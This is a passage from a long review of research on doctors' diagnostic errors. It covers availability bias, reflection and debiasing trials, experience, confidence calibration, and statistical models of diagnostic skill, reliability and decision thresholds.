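Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues investigated why only some doctors are misled. They gave the same kind of task to 62 residents in Rotterdam, who averaged 3.4 years in practice. Some first read cases of hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and the others read cases of heart attack and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by vitamin deficiency. All then diagnosed the same eight new cases, four resembling each pair of diseases. For instance, a case of coeliac disease could look like inflammatory bowel disease.

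Afterwards the residents took a knowledge test. They saw the name of a disease and then 24 findings, one at a time, and had two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to the disease. The researchers scored only the findings that distinguish the disease from its usual alternatives, and divided the residents into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.

On the four cases where they might be misled, the lower-knowledge residents gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, and the higher-knowledge residents 0.35 times. On the other four cases, the two groups gave the corresponding wrong diagnoses about equally often (0.61 and 0.52). The groups had similar amounts of clinical experience and spent almost exactly the same time on the cases where they might be misled, about 79 seconds each, so the higher-knowledge residents don't seem to have done better by thinking for longer.

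This fits the narrower knowledge claim well, but the residents as a whole were not significantly misled, and even in the lower-knowledge half the increase from 0.61 to 0.97 could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers also didn't control who knew more, so residents who can sort findings correctly in two seconds may be better diagnosticians in other ways.

Randomly choosing which doctors are taught the knowledge avoids this last problem. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) trained 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian hospitals. Each resident spent two hours on vignettes of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. They compared the possible diagnoses for each patient, listed the findings that distinguished them, and checked their lists against experts' lists. A week later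 they read a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed six new vignettes, three of which resembled that case.

On the vignettes that resembled the case they had just read, residents trained on that group of diseases scored 0.40 on average, compared with 0.24 for those trained on the other group. They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often (0.30 versus 0.60 times). Mamede and colleagues conclude that the training protected residents against the bias.

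That conclusion is a little too strong. Every resident had trained on one group of diseases, so those without training for the misleading vignettes did have training for the other three. The published averages are easier to interpret when arranged by whether residents had trained on the diseases in question:

| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Trained on these diseases | Not trained on these diseases |
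|---|---|---|
| After a misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without a misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Training raised accuracy by 0.16 after a misleading case and by 0.05 without one. It may therefore help more when a doctor has been misled, but the difference between the two gains is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Taking both rows together, residents did significantly better on diseases they had trained on (p = 0.02). So the experiment is good evidence that two hours spent on the differences between diseases improves diagnosis a week later, but weaker evidence that this knowledge works specifically against bias.

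### Slowing down, reflecting and learning about biases

Staal and colleagues found that the residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 seconds over incorrect ones. If fast thinking caused most errors, the incorrect diagnoses should have been the quicker ones. Earlier studies had compared fast doctors with slow ones, who might differ in ability, but Staal and colleagues compared each resident's correct answers with their own mistakes. The obvious explanation is that people answer easy cases both quickly and correctly, so the result doesn't show that a doctor would gain nothing by spending longer on a hard case.

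Staal and colleagues also found weak evidence for the bias account. When they looked only at the cases where the earlier diagnosis had come up somewhat more often, residents gave that wrong diagnosis as quickly as a correct one (115 seconds) and took longer over other mistakes (136 seconds). The difference was not significant, and only 28 residents had made the error. If it holds up, errors from availability may be fast, even if most errors are not.

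Trials that change how long doctors think are more informative. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes several. Residents told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. Slowing down also didn't help trainees or faculty in a randomised trial that used vignettes designed to induce bias. *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen, 2015) studied time pressure and interruptions in residents and emergency physicians, and Hartigan and colleagues report that a trial of this kind found no benefit from slower, uninterrupted work. In the first of three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions* (2022), researchers stopped 42 residents halfway through each case to solve word puzzles, and could not show that the interruptions harmed their diagnoses. If doctors depended on deliberate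 thinking to catch their mistakes, interrupting it should make their diagnoses less accurate.

Guided reflection requires doctors to go back to the findings, not just take more time. It seems to help only people who know enough to use it. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave four cases to 186 fourth- and fifth-year students. One group wrote down a first impression. The others also had to list two or six alternatives, with the evidence for and against each, before making a final choice.

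The students who reflected were right in 42% of cases with the short version and 41% with the long one, compared with 47% for first impressions alone, a difference that could be chance. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Changing it didn't help overall, since 30 changes corrected a mistake and 40 replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The students had written down the right disease somewhere in about 70% of cases, so they often thought of it but didn't choose it. One would expect this of people who don't know which findings distinguish the diseases on their list. Hartigan and colleagues describe another experiment by Mamede's group in which careful deliberation helped residents with complex cases but made students less accurate.

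However, knowledge isn't always enough for reflection to work. The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on dengue fever, in which availability bias led residents to wrong diagnoses that reflection could not always correct.

Courses that teach doctors about biases have a mixed record. Hartigan and colleagues report that residents learned to recognise biases after a year-long course, but nobody checked whether they made fewer errors. Training students to use debiasing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases, and a debiasing tool did not help residents and cardiology fellows read ECGs. But a randomised trial by Jenkins found that mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The 2026 teaching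 guide also cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students did better after similar teaching.

Both successful studies used cases written to contain the biases that participants had just learned about, but doctors on a ward don't know which patients are likely to trigger a bias. *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (Reuters Health) quotes an editorial on the 2010 experiment in which Pauker and Wong make a similar objection to reflection. They argue that reflection takes time, so doctors can only use it selectively, and that nobody has explained how doctors can tell when a useful shortcut has become a bias.

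Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, conclude that research does not support teaching residents to correct biases by analytical thinking. This seems right for general courses and instructions to slow down. Biases can still matter, because recent cases and articles did mislead some residents, and knowledge seems to affect whether a doctor corrects the mistake. Most plausibly, a misleading case makes a doctor think of the wrong disease, and a doctor who knows which findings don't fit can then reject it.

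### What this means for senior doctors

The paper on the 2010 experiment suggested that doctors with many years of practice "may be even more susceptible to the availability bias than second-year residents". The argument was that doctors rely more on fast thinking as they gain experience. But this is an inference from residents one year apart, and no senior doctors took part.

The later experiments don't support a steady rise in susceptibility with experience. The residents in the 2020 Rotterdam experiment had more experience on average than second-years, and Staal and colleagues' residents were in their first to sixth years. Neither group was significantly misled overall. The experiments used different cases, so their results can't be properly compared, but they give some reason not to assume that the increase from first to second year continues throughout a career.

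Experience could make diagnostic errors more or less likely. A senior doctor has seen more patients who might come to mind at the wrong moment, but has also had more chances to learn what separates similar diseases. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 patients have coeliac disease that looks like inflammatory bowel disease. A junior doctor thinks of inflammatory bowel disease first for 40 of them and notices the mismatch in half of those, which leaves 20 errors. A senior doctor thinks of it first for 60. If the senior doctor notices the mismatch in three quarters of those patients, 15 errors remain, but if the senior doctor notices it in only 60%, 24 remain. Knowing that senior doctors rely more on intuition is therefore not enough to tell whether they make more errors.

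A single recent patient may also matter less to a doctor who remembers many others. One more patient with inflammatory bowel disease is a big addition for a resident who has seen three, but hardly noticeable for a specialist who has seen 500, unless the case was memorable. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a doctor who often treats heart attacks and might mistake a torn aorta for another heart attack. If the same doctor had once missed a torn aorta, with dramatic consequences, they might instead mistake a heart attack for a torn aorta.

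There is little direct evidence on senior doctors, and most of it concerns other biases. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues write that experts and novices can be equally vulnerable to bias, citing a study by Brewer and colleagues on how irrelevant starting figures influence the judgements of doctors and patients. Hartigan and colleagues write that experienced doctors commit to a diagnosis earlier. They also describe a small study of emergency physicians in which residents were more likely than attendings to reach a quick diagnosis by explaining away findings that didn't fit. Both could be true if senior doctors decide sooner but take more notice of contrary evidence.

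To test the 2010 inference, researchers would have to show the same misleading cases to junior and senior doctors and measure what each knows about the diseases involved. They should also include patients for whom the recent diagnosis is correct. Otherwise, a doctor who makes good use of recent experience would look no better than one who ignores it.

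## Accuracy and confidence over a medical career

Doctors clearly get better at diagnosis while they train. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave the same ten written cases to 72 trainees in maxillofacial surgery, a dental specialty, in Peshawar, Pakistan. The 36 fourth-years made significantly fewer mistakes than the 36 first-years. The size of the improvement is harder to establish. Khan and colleagues report that fourth-years were "0.64 times less likely" to make errors, but that figure is actually how the odds of being a fourth-year changed with each extra error.

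Most doctors then practise for decades, and it is much less clear whether their diagnoses keep improving.

### Years in practice and quality of care

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed research published between 1966 and June 2004 that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care. More experienced doctors did worse on every outcome in 32 of the 62 sets of results (52%). In another 13 (21%), they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. They did better in only two.

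Most of these results have little to do with diagnosis, though.

| What researchers measured | Sets of results | Experienced doctors did worse on some or all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Health outcomes, such as deaths | 7 | 4 |

Even the second row is mostly about screening and prevention, such as whether doctors recommended mammograms or ordered the right regular tests for patients with diabetes. A doctor who forgets to offer mammograms may still be very good at diagnosing a patient who has a lump. Only one of the 24 clearly involved scoring whether doctors named the right disease. Its researchers surveyed 278 psychiatrists about depression in patients with other illnesses, and the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 40% lower for every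 ten extra years of age or practice.

Another of the 24 studies covered 454 doctors in Hawaii and seems to have assessed them largely on how they investigated their patients. Doctors who had practised for 6 to 15 years did best, and those with less or more experience did worse. If this pattern is common, researchers who look only for a steady rise or fall will miss it.

Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors may be better diagnosticians, and say this has "not been rigorously assessed". Their count also gives a survey of 56 family physicians the same weight as one of several thousand doctors. Researchers who found no link with age may not have reported it.

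Ajmi and Aase (2021), in *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, repeated the review for research published from June 2004 to November 2020, and the balance almost reversed. More experienced doctors did better on at least some outcomes in 27 of 63 sets of results (43%) and worse in 14 (22%), with no difference in the other 22. But Ajmi and Aase also counted the number of patients treated as a measure of experience, and most of their studies reported health outcomes, whereas Choudhry and colleagues had mostly found studies of knowledge and adherence to guidelines. When Ajmi and Aase compared only health outcomes, the reviews disagreed less. The clearest advantage of experience was in safety, especially in surgery, where the advantage may come from operating skill.

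Two of the studies that Ajmi and Aase describe are closer to diagnosis. Berk and colleagues had peers review 829 emergency cases that had ended badly or raised concerns. Doctors with at least a year and a half of experience were about a third less likely to have made an error of judgement. This supports the idea that doctors improve early in their careers, but it doesn't show what happens in later decades. Mehrotra and colleagues studied how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 104,618 patients examined with an endoscope. The detection rate was 6% higher for doctors less than nine years out of residency than for those 27 to 51 years out. Finding an adenoma depends heavily on looking carefully, so the result may not apply to tasks like working out why a patient is tired.

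### Older doctors and hospital deaths

Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists (doctors who work mainly with hospital inpatients). Hospitalists usually work in shifts, so a patient tends to get whoever is on duty, and older doctors should not end up with sicker patients. The patients of younger and older doctors did look similar.

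After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the share of patients who died within 30 days was 10.8% for doctors under 40, 11.1% for those in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. If the doctor's age caused the difference, one death would be avoided for every 77 patients treated by a doctor under 40 instead of one aged 60 or over.

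The link between a doctor's age and patient deaths depended on how many patients the doctor treated. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each extra decade of the doctor's age was associated with 19% higher odds of a patient dying. The increase was 6% for doctors with about 90 to 200 admissions and not significant for those with more than 200. Frequent practice may maintain doctors' skills, but Tsugawa and colleagues point out that doctors whose skills are declining might also choose, or be encouraged, to treat fewer patients. Their data can't separate these explanations.

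Deaths are also a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. An older doctor might recognise sepsis as reliably as a younger one but treat it in an outdated way. The analysis also adjusted for each patient's recorded diagnosis, which would partly hide diagnostic errors. If a doctor mistook a heart attack for pneumonia and nobody corrected the record, the patient would be compared with pneumonia patients.

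*Practice Trends and Characteristics of US Hospitalists From 2012 to 2018* (Ryskina, Shultz and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients die less often when their hospitalist has practised longer. This seems to contradict Tsugawa and colleagues' finding, but both could be right if hospitalists improve in their first few years and decline much later. Tsugawa and colleagues put all doctors under 40 in one group, which would hide an early improvement.

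### Junior and senior doctors on the same cases

The most direct evidence comes from giving doctors at different career stages the same cases, and qualified doctors often differ little in accuracy on these tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, specialists and residents did not differ significantly in how often they matched pictures of skin disease to the right diagnosis, though both did better than students. AHRQ PSNet's *Assessment of a simulated case-based measurement of physician diagnostic performance* (2019) summarises research by Chatterjee and colleagues with simulated online cases, in which attendings and residents were both more accurate than students. Attendings were also more efficient than residents, an advantage that a comparison of accuracy alone would miss.

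*Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* reports how often rheumatologists, specialists in joint and immune diseases, had the right diagnosis among their top three. For each extra year of work experience, the odds of this were multiplied by 0.98 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.03). Compounded over ten years, that interval runs from about half the odds to about a third higher, so the result is not precise evidence that experience has no effect.

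Small samples make the problem worse. In Bethesda, Maryland, 15 board-certified internists and ten residents each watched three short videos of consultations, with actors playing the doctor and patient. The cases were HIV, colorectal cancer and diabetes. Their presentations were meant to be straightforward, but the patients spoke little English, were emotionally volatile, or both. Eight of the internists (53%) and four of the residents (40%) diagnosed the diabetes correctly, and the groups did not differ significantly on any case. With so few people, the diabetes result is compatible with anything from residents being about 25 percentage points better to internists being about 50 points better. Three cases are also too few to measure anyone's general skill.

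The same experiment shows that judging diagnosis by treatment can be misleading. In the HIV case, 13% of internists and 10% of residents made the correct diagnosis, but 27% of internists and 30% of residents proposed a correct treatment plan.

Cases that are too easy, or that almost nobody can solve, can hide a difference between senior and junior doctors however many take part. All 12 participants in the Minnesota heart study diagnosed the straightforward defect correctly, so students and faculty members would have scored the same on a test made up of cases like it. To find out whether senior doctors are better, researchers need many cases that some qualified doctors get right and others get wrong.

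### Doctors with a reputation for diagnosis

Kumar, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians*, identified experts by asking internists at the University of Iowa which of their colleagues were expert diagnosticians. The 17 doctors who received at least five nominations and 19 randomly chosen colleagues then filled in the Diagnostic Thinking Inventory, a 41-item questionnaire on how they approach a case.

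The nominated experts did not score significantly higher overall, but they did on one of four aspects of reasoning, the search for and selection of illness scripts (4.46 against 4.13, p = 0.029). Kumar and colleagues conclude that experts are more proficient at this. The evidence is weak, because a result like this is fairly likely to occur by chance when several comparisons are made. The questionnaire measures how doctors think they reason, and one of the items on illness scripts is about how much doubt they usually have about their final diagnosis, so the difference could partly reflect confidence.

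Choosing experts by reputation avoids assuming that every doctor with 25 years' experience is an expert. But it did not remove the influence of seniority, since the nominated doctors had practised for an average of 25.4 years, against 21.3 for their colleagues. Reputation also doesn't measure accuracy. Doctors may notice who speaks persuasively about difficult cases without knowing how often that person is right, and Kumar and colleagues did not give either group any patients to diagnose.

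### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how well a doctor's stated confidence matches the share of their diagnoses that are right. Suppose a doctor makes ten diagnoses and is 80% sure of each. The doctor is well calibrated if eight are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are.

A doctor can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which of their diagnoses are wrong. A doctor who is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but those reports don't help decide which patients need a second opinion.

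Friedman and colleagues (2005) studied this second ability in 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. Each participant diagnosed nine difficult cases, which often left out test results that would have revealed the diagnosis. The researchers measured confidence by whether participants wanted further help, according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005). Confidence and correctness were "aligned" if participants were confident and right, or doubtful and wrong.

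| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence aligned with correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Alignment from always expecting to be wrong | about 74% | 56% | 50% |

The students' accuracy can be calculated from the overall rate of 40%, since the groups were the same size. Faculty members were somewhat more accurate than residents, but their confidence was no better aligned with whether they were correct. The students' confidence was the best aligned, which Friedman attributes to their knowing that the cases were too hard for them.

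The bottom row is calculated from the accuracy figures. A student who doubted every answer would have been aligned about 74% of the time, so the students' actual judgements added only about 4 points, compared with 7 for the residents and 14 for the faculty members. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the senior doctors' confidence was more informative than the similar alignment figures imply.

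Both residents and faculty members doubted a correct diagnosis more often than they were confident in a wrong one. Residents were confident and wrong in about 15% of cases, and faculty members in about 13%. However, a careful doctor may want help even with a diagnosis that is probably right, so the researchers may have counted some caution as lack of confidence.

Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked doctors directly how confident they were, and found much more overconfidence. They gave 118 US general internists two easier and two harder vignettes. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If those ratings are read as percentages, the internists were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for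 fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover a mistake.

The internists' confidence barely reflected how hard the cases were, but the residents tested by Staal and colleagues were clearly more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. The rheumatologists' confidence was less informative. On average, they put their chance of being right at 61% when the correct disease was among their top three diagnoses and at 55% when it was not. They were also overconfident, since they listed the correct disease in their top three only 42% of the time.

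### More accurate but no better calibrated

Suppose a resident makes 100 diagnoses, is 70% sure on average, and gets 60 right. Ten years later, the same doctor gets 75 out of 100 right but is 85% sure on average. The doctor makes fewer mistakes but is still overconfident by 10 points. This could easily happen if treating more patients makes diseases feel more familiar, because familiarity can raise a doctor's confidence in wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

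Confidence seems to rise with seniority in some fields. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, consultants were 92% confident on average and residents and fellows 75%, while both groups took about three and a half minutes per case. The consultants' extra confidence would be justified only if they were also right about 17 percentage points more often.

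But seniority doesn't always make overconfidence worse. In the dermatology comparison, students were the most overconfident, because they were less accurate than the residents but not significantly less confident. Friedman's students faced long, difficult cases and seem to have known that the cases were beyond their ability. Students may find it harder to recognise their limits when looking at a picture of a rash.

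### Why improvement might stop

Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible reason older doctors perform worse is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and may not update them regularly. The 12 studies of knowledge support this. Three of them, published between 1987 and 1991, tested what doctors knew about HIV, which the older participants could not have learned about at medical school. Older doctors also did worse on general examinations, though most of the doctors who took them were volunteers.

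If outdated knowledge were the main problem in diagnosis, older doctors would do worst on new diseases and new tests, and about as well as before on diseases whose symptoms have not changed. None of the studies described here tested this. In the data on hospital deaths, older doctors with many patients did as well as younger ones, which suggests that time since training is not enough on its own to cause a decline.

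Weak feedback is a better explanation for a plateau, because doctors often don't find out that a diagnosis was wrong. An endoscopist learns from the laboratory whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but usually doesn't hear about growths they missed. *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* argues that doctors underestimate how often they are wrong partly because of the systems they work in. Meyer suggests in *Bold and Wrong* that doctors may never have been taught to assess their own diagnostic performance.

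Missing feedback would also explain why calibration might not improve even when accuracy does. Doctors can learn more about diseases from books, colleagues and the patients they follow up, but to correct their confidence they have to find out how often they were wrong. They may already have some sense of their own ability, since Hayashino and colleagues found that Japanese trainees who rated their own competence more highly also scored better on vignettes. Missing feedback is a less convincing explanation of decline, because it should stop doctors from improving but not make them worse. Researchers could test the feedback explanation by randomly choosing some doctors to receive regular reports on what happened to their patients, and seeing whether their accuracy and calibration improve.

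Older and younger doctors also trained in different periods. Hospital medicine only became a specialty in the 1990s, so many of the older hospitalists probably began in primary care, while younger ones trained for hospital work from the start. Tsugawa and colleagues consider this as likely an explanation as declining skill. If training is the explanation, today's younger hospitalists may do as well at 60 as they do now. The change between the two reviews also fits this explanation, since most doctors who trained before modern guidelines had retired by the time of the later studies. But researchers had also changed what they measured, which could have produced much of the change in results.

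Following the same doctors for decades would rule out differences between generations. Choudhry and colleagues consider this impractical and point out that medicine would change in the meantime. Researchers could partly address that problem by giving new groups of young doctors the same cases every few years, as long as the correct diagnoses had not changed.

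## Mathematical models of diagnostic skill

The simplest mathematical model of diagnosis represents each doctor's skill as a single number that rises with seniority. If this model were right, a consultant would be more likely than a registrar to diagnose any given case correctly, and a hospital could judge its doctors by their years in practice instead of testing them.

Some results from earlier sections don't fit a model that uses seniority as a single measure of each doctor's skill. In the Minnesota heart study, fellows who had seen about 400 patients did no better than trainees who had seen about 150. A better measure than seniority might account for this. But Rikers and colleagues found that cardiologists did better on heart cases and pulmonologists did better on lung cases, and no single number per doctor can produce that pattern.

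### Case specificity

A doctor's success on one case only weakly predicts success on the next. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported this pattern, called case specificity, in 1978. In a 2005 review, Norman put typical correlations between cases at 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, results on one case account for only 9% of the variation in results on another.

Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, adds that this happens even within a specialty, and concludes that reasoning ability is not a "trait" that a doctor either has or lacks. He compares it to reading. In a study that used 11 reading tests, 56% of good readers did badly on at least one, and 58% of poor readers did very well on at least one. Chance could explain the good readers' result, because a reader with a 7% chance of doing badly by fluke on each test would do badly on at least one of the 11 about 55%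 of the time.

Because luck also affects doctors' results, a low correlation between cases is not enough to show that doctors' skill varies from case to case. If each doctor had the same chance of being right on every case, there would be no case specificity. But if those chances averaged 60% across doctors, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, right-or-wrong results on any two cases would still correlate at only about 0.09.

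Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia*, analysed an examination for senior trainees in Australia and New Zealand. Each candidate examines two intensive-care patients, presenting the findings and answering questions on tests and treatment after each. Two examiners mark each case out of 10. Their marks for the same case correlated at 0.91, but the examiners had discussed the candidate before settling on their marks. Candidates' marks on their two cases correlated at only 0.30.

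Hoffman and colleagues attributed 25% of the variation in marks to differences between candidates, 3.5% to differences between examiners and 63% to cases. Because candidates saw different patients, the analysis could not separate how hard a case was from how much the candidate knew about that particular illness, and the 63% includes both. The candidates had all passed a written examination, which probably made them more alike than trainees in general and lowered the correlation.

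The case may not be the right unit for modelling diagnostic skill. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students in *How specific is case specificity?* Each examination had about 35 written cases, with questions on gathering information, diagnosis or treatment. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions about the same patient. For instance, a student might diagnose a patient correctly but choose the wrong treatment. Some of that 80% must also be due to luck, since each student answered each question only once.

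The best evidence that a doctor's skill really differs between diseases comes from studies in which the differences were predictable. Luck can't explain why specialists do better in their own fields, or why two hours of training on jaundice or chronic diarrhoea improved Brazilian residents' diagnoses of the diseases they had studied. A model therefore needs to allow the same doctor to be good at diagnosing some diseases and poor at diagnosing others.

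### A model with domains and difficulty

One such model works with log-odds. The odds of a correct diagnosis are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and −1 means 27%. The model is:

log [ p(i,j) / (1 − p(i,j)) ] = g(i) + s(i,d) − b(j)

- p(i,j) is the probability that doctor i diagnoses case j correctly.
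- g(i) is the doctor's general skill.
- d is the domain that case j belongs to, such as heart disease.
- s(i,d) is how much better or worse the doctor is in that domain than in general.
- b(j) is the difficulty of the case.

The skill and difficulty values are meaningful only under two conventions. Each doctor's domain skills must average zero, because otherwise one could subtract any amount from the doctor's general skill and add it to every domain skill without changing the predictions. The average difficulty must also be fixed, for example at zero, because adding the same amount to every doctor's general skill and to every difficulty would also leave the predictions unchanged.

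Suppose a cardiologist has a general skill of 1, with adjustments of +1.5 for heart disease and −1.5 for hormone disorders. A resident in endocrinology has a general skill of 0, with adjustments of −1 for heart disease and +1 for hormone disorders. Both see one heart disease case and one hormone disorder case, each with a difficulty of 1.

| Chance of a correct diagnosis (invented figures) | Heart case | Hormone case |
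|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 82% | 18% |
| Endocrinology resident | 12% | 50% |

The cardiologist is the better diagnostician overall but would be the wrong doctor to ask about the thyroid patient from Montreal.

The model also explains why doctors of different skill perform similarly on easy cases. If one doctor has a 50% chance of diagnosing a case correctly, a doctor whose skill is one unit higher has a 73% chance. On a case so easy that the first doctor has a 95% chance, the more skilled doctor has a 98% chance.

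Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, fitted a similar model to 71 language models. They sampled 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 11 medical topics and estimated a separate ability for each topic, instead of a general skill plus adjustments. They also gave each question a second number for how sharply it separates strong from weak language models. Some language models were much better at some topics than others, which their overall scores did not show.

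To test the method, they estimated the questions' properties from 57 of the AI models. They then estimated each remaining model's ability from its answers to 80% of the questions and predicted whether it would answer the rest correctly. These predictions were right 83.3% of the time, but if the AI models answered 75% of questions correctly, predicting "correct" every time would be right 75% of the time.

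Luo and colleagues also checked that the questions in each topic measured a single ability, and dropped those that didn't fit. Most topics had 55 to 69 questions left, but communication skills had only 31. Anyone who models doctors faces the same problem, because a textbook topic such as "heart disease" may involve one skill or several.

Correcting for difficulty changed the rankings only slightly. Luo and colleagues compared the corrected ranking and the raw-accuracy ranking with six outside benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the corrected ranking's agreement was 0.03 to 0.04 higher on four benchmarks and the same on two. A small difference is to be expected when everyone answers the same questions. The correction should matter more when doctors see different patients, as they do at work.

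Collecting enough data from doctors is also much harder. Even with 71 AI models and 1,100 questions, Luo and colleagues could not get stable estimates from a single statistical model covering all the topics. The 112 doctors in Hertwig and colleagues' study diagnosed six cases each, far too few to estimate any one doctor's skill in several domains.

### Why a few cases rank doctors badly

The domain model still treats a doctor as equally good at all heart cases of the same difficulty. Adding a separate skill for each doctor on each case would fit any set of results perfectly but predict nothing. A more useful approach is to estimate how much a doctor's skill usually varies between such cases, and use that estimate to work out how many cases a test needs.

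Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between doctors. If every doctor diagnoses the same n cases, then:

reliability = person variance / (person variance + person-by-case variance / n)

Person variance measures how much doctors differ in the average score they would get over a very large number of cases. Person-by-case variance measures how much a doctor's score on a single case departs from what that doctor's average and the difficulty of the case would predict, including departures due to luck. The formula divides this variance by n because scores above and below the prediction increasingly cancel out as the number of cases grows.

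The illustrative figures below use a person variance of 1 and a person-by-case variance of 9, which give a correlation of 0.1 between two cases, the bottom of the range that Norman reports. The last column compares two doctors whose true skill differs by one standard deviation, under the assumption that person-by-case effects are normally distributed.

| Number of cases | Reliability | Chance that the weaker doctor scores higher |
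|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 23% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 7% |

A four-case test would rank these two doctors in the wrong order about a third of the time, even though one is clearly better.

The real examination in intensive care has a reliability of 0.42, and only 35% of the candidates who reach this stage pass both cases. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that candidates would need 11 cases each to reach 0.8, the usual minimum for an important medical examination. Adding examiners would help much less than adding cases. Two examiners on each of two cases give a reliability of 0.42, while one examiner on each of four cases gives 0.57 with the same number of marks. Giving all candidates the same patients, if that were possible, would also help, because nobody would lose marks for drawing a harder case.

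Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the person variance were 4 instead of 1, because the group ranged from students to consultants, ten cases would give a reliability of 0.82. The same ten cases would give a much lower reliability in a group made up only of consultants.

Researchers can still use a test that ranks individual doctors badly to compare groups. If 200 residents and 200 consultants all diagnose the same four cases, unexpectedly good and bad individual results mostly cancel out, and the two group averages will be quite precise. But those averages are only for those four cases. The other group might do better on a different four, and testing more doctors on the same cases would not reveal this.

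### Skill and decision threshold

A doctor deciding whether a patient has a particular disease can miss it when it is present or diagnose it when it is absent, and can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the doctor's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones and the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the doctor requires before calling the disease present.

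The theory assumes that each patient gives the doctor an impression of a certain strength. Impressions of patients without the disease follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of patients with the disease follow the same curve, moved up by an amount called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap, and the more skilled the doctor. The doctor calls the disease present when the impression is stronger than the threshold, c. This gives:

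share of disease detected = Φ(d′ − c)

false alarms among patients without the disease = Φ(−c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose two readers of X-rays both have a d′ of 1.5, but Reader A has a threshold of 0.75 and Reader B has one of 1.25. Each reads X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 77% | 60% |
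| False alarms | 23% | 11% |
| Patients with the disease missed | 23 | 40 |
| Patients without the disease called ill | 204 | 95 |
| All patients classified correctly | 77% | 86% |

Reader B has the higher accuracy but misses 17 more sick patients. Calling every patient healthy would give an even higher accuracy, 90%, but would miss all 100 sick patients. Which reader is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Reader B avoids 109 false alarms but adds those 17 misses, so Reader A's threshold is better if a miss is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm.

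*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) applied this kind of model to radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays in American veterans' hospitals. Patients reached the radiologists more or less at random, so the radiologists should have had similar patients, yet some diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others.

Chan and colleagues found that the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, like Readers A and B, those who diagnosed more would have missed less, so they must also have differed in skill. In their model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. The model also suggests that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones therefore use lower thresholds, which is sensible when they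 can't easily tell which patients are ill.

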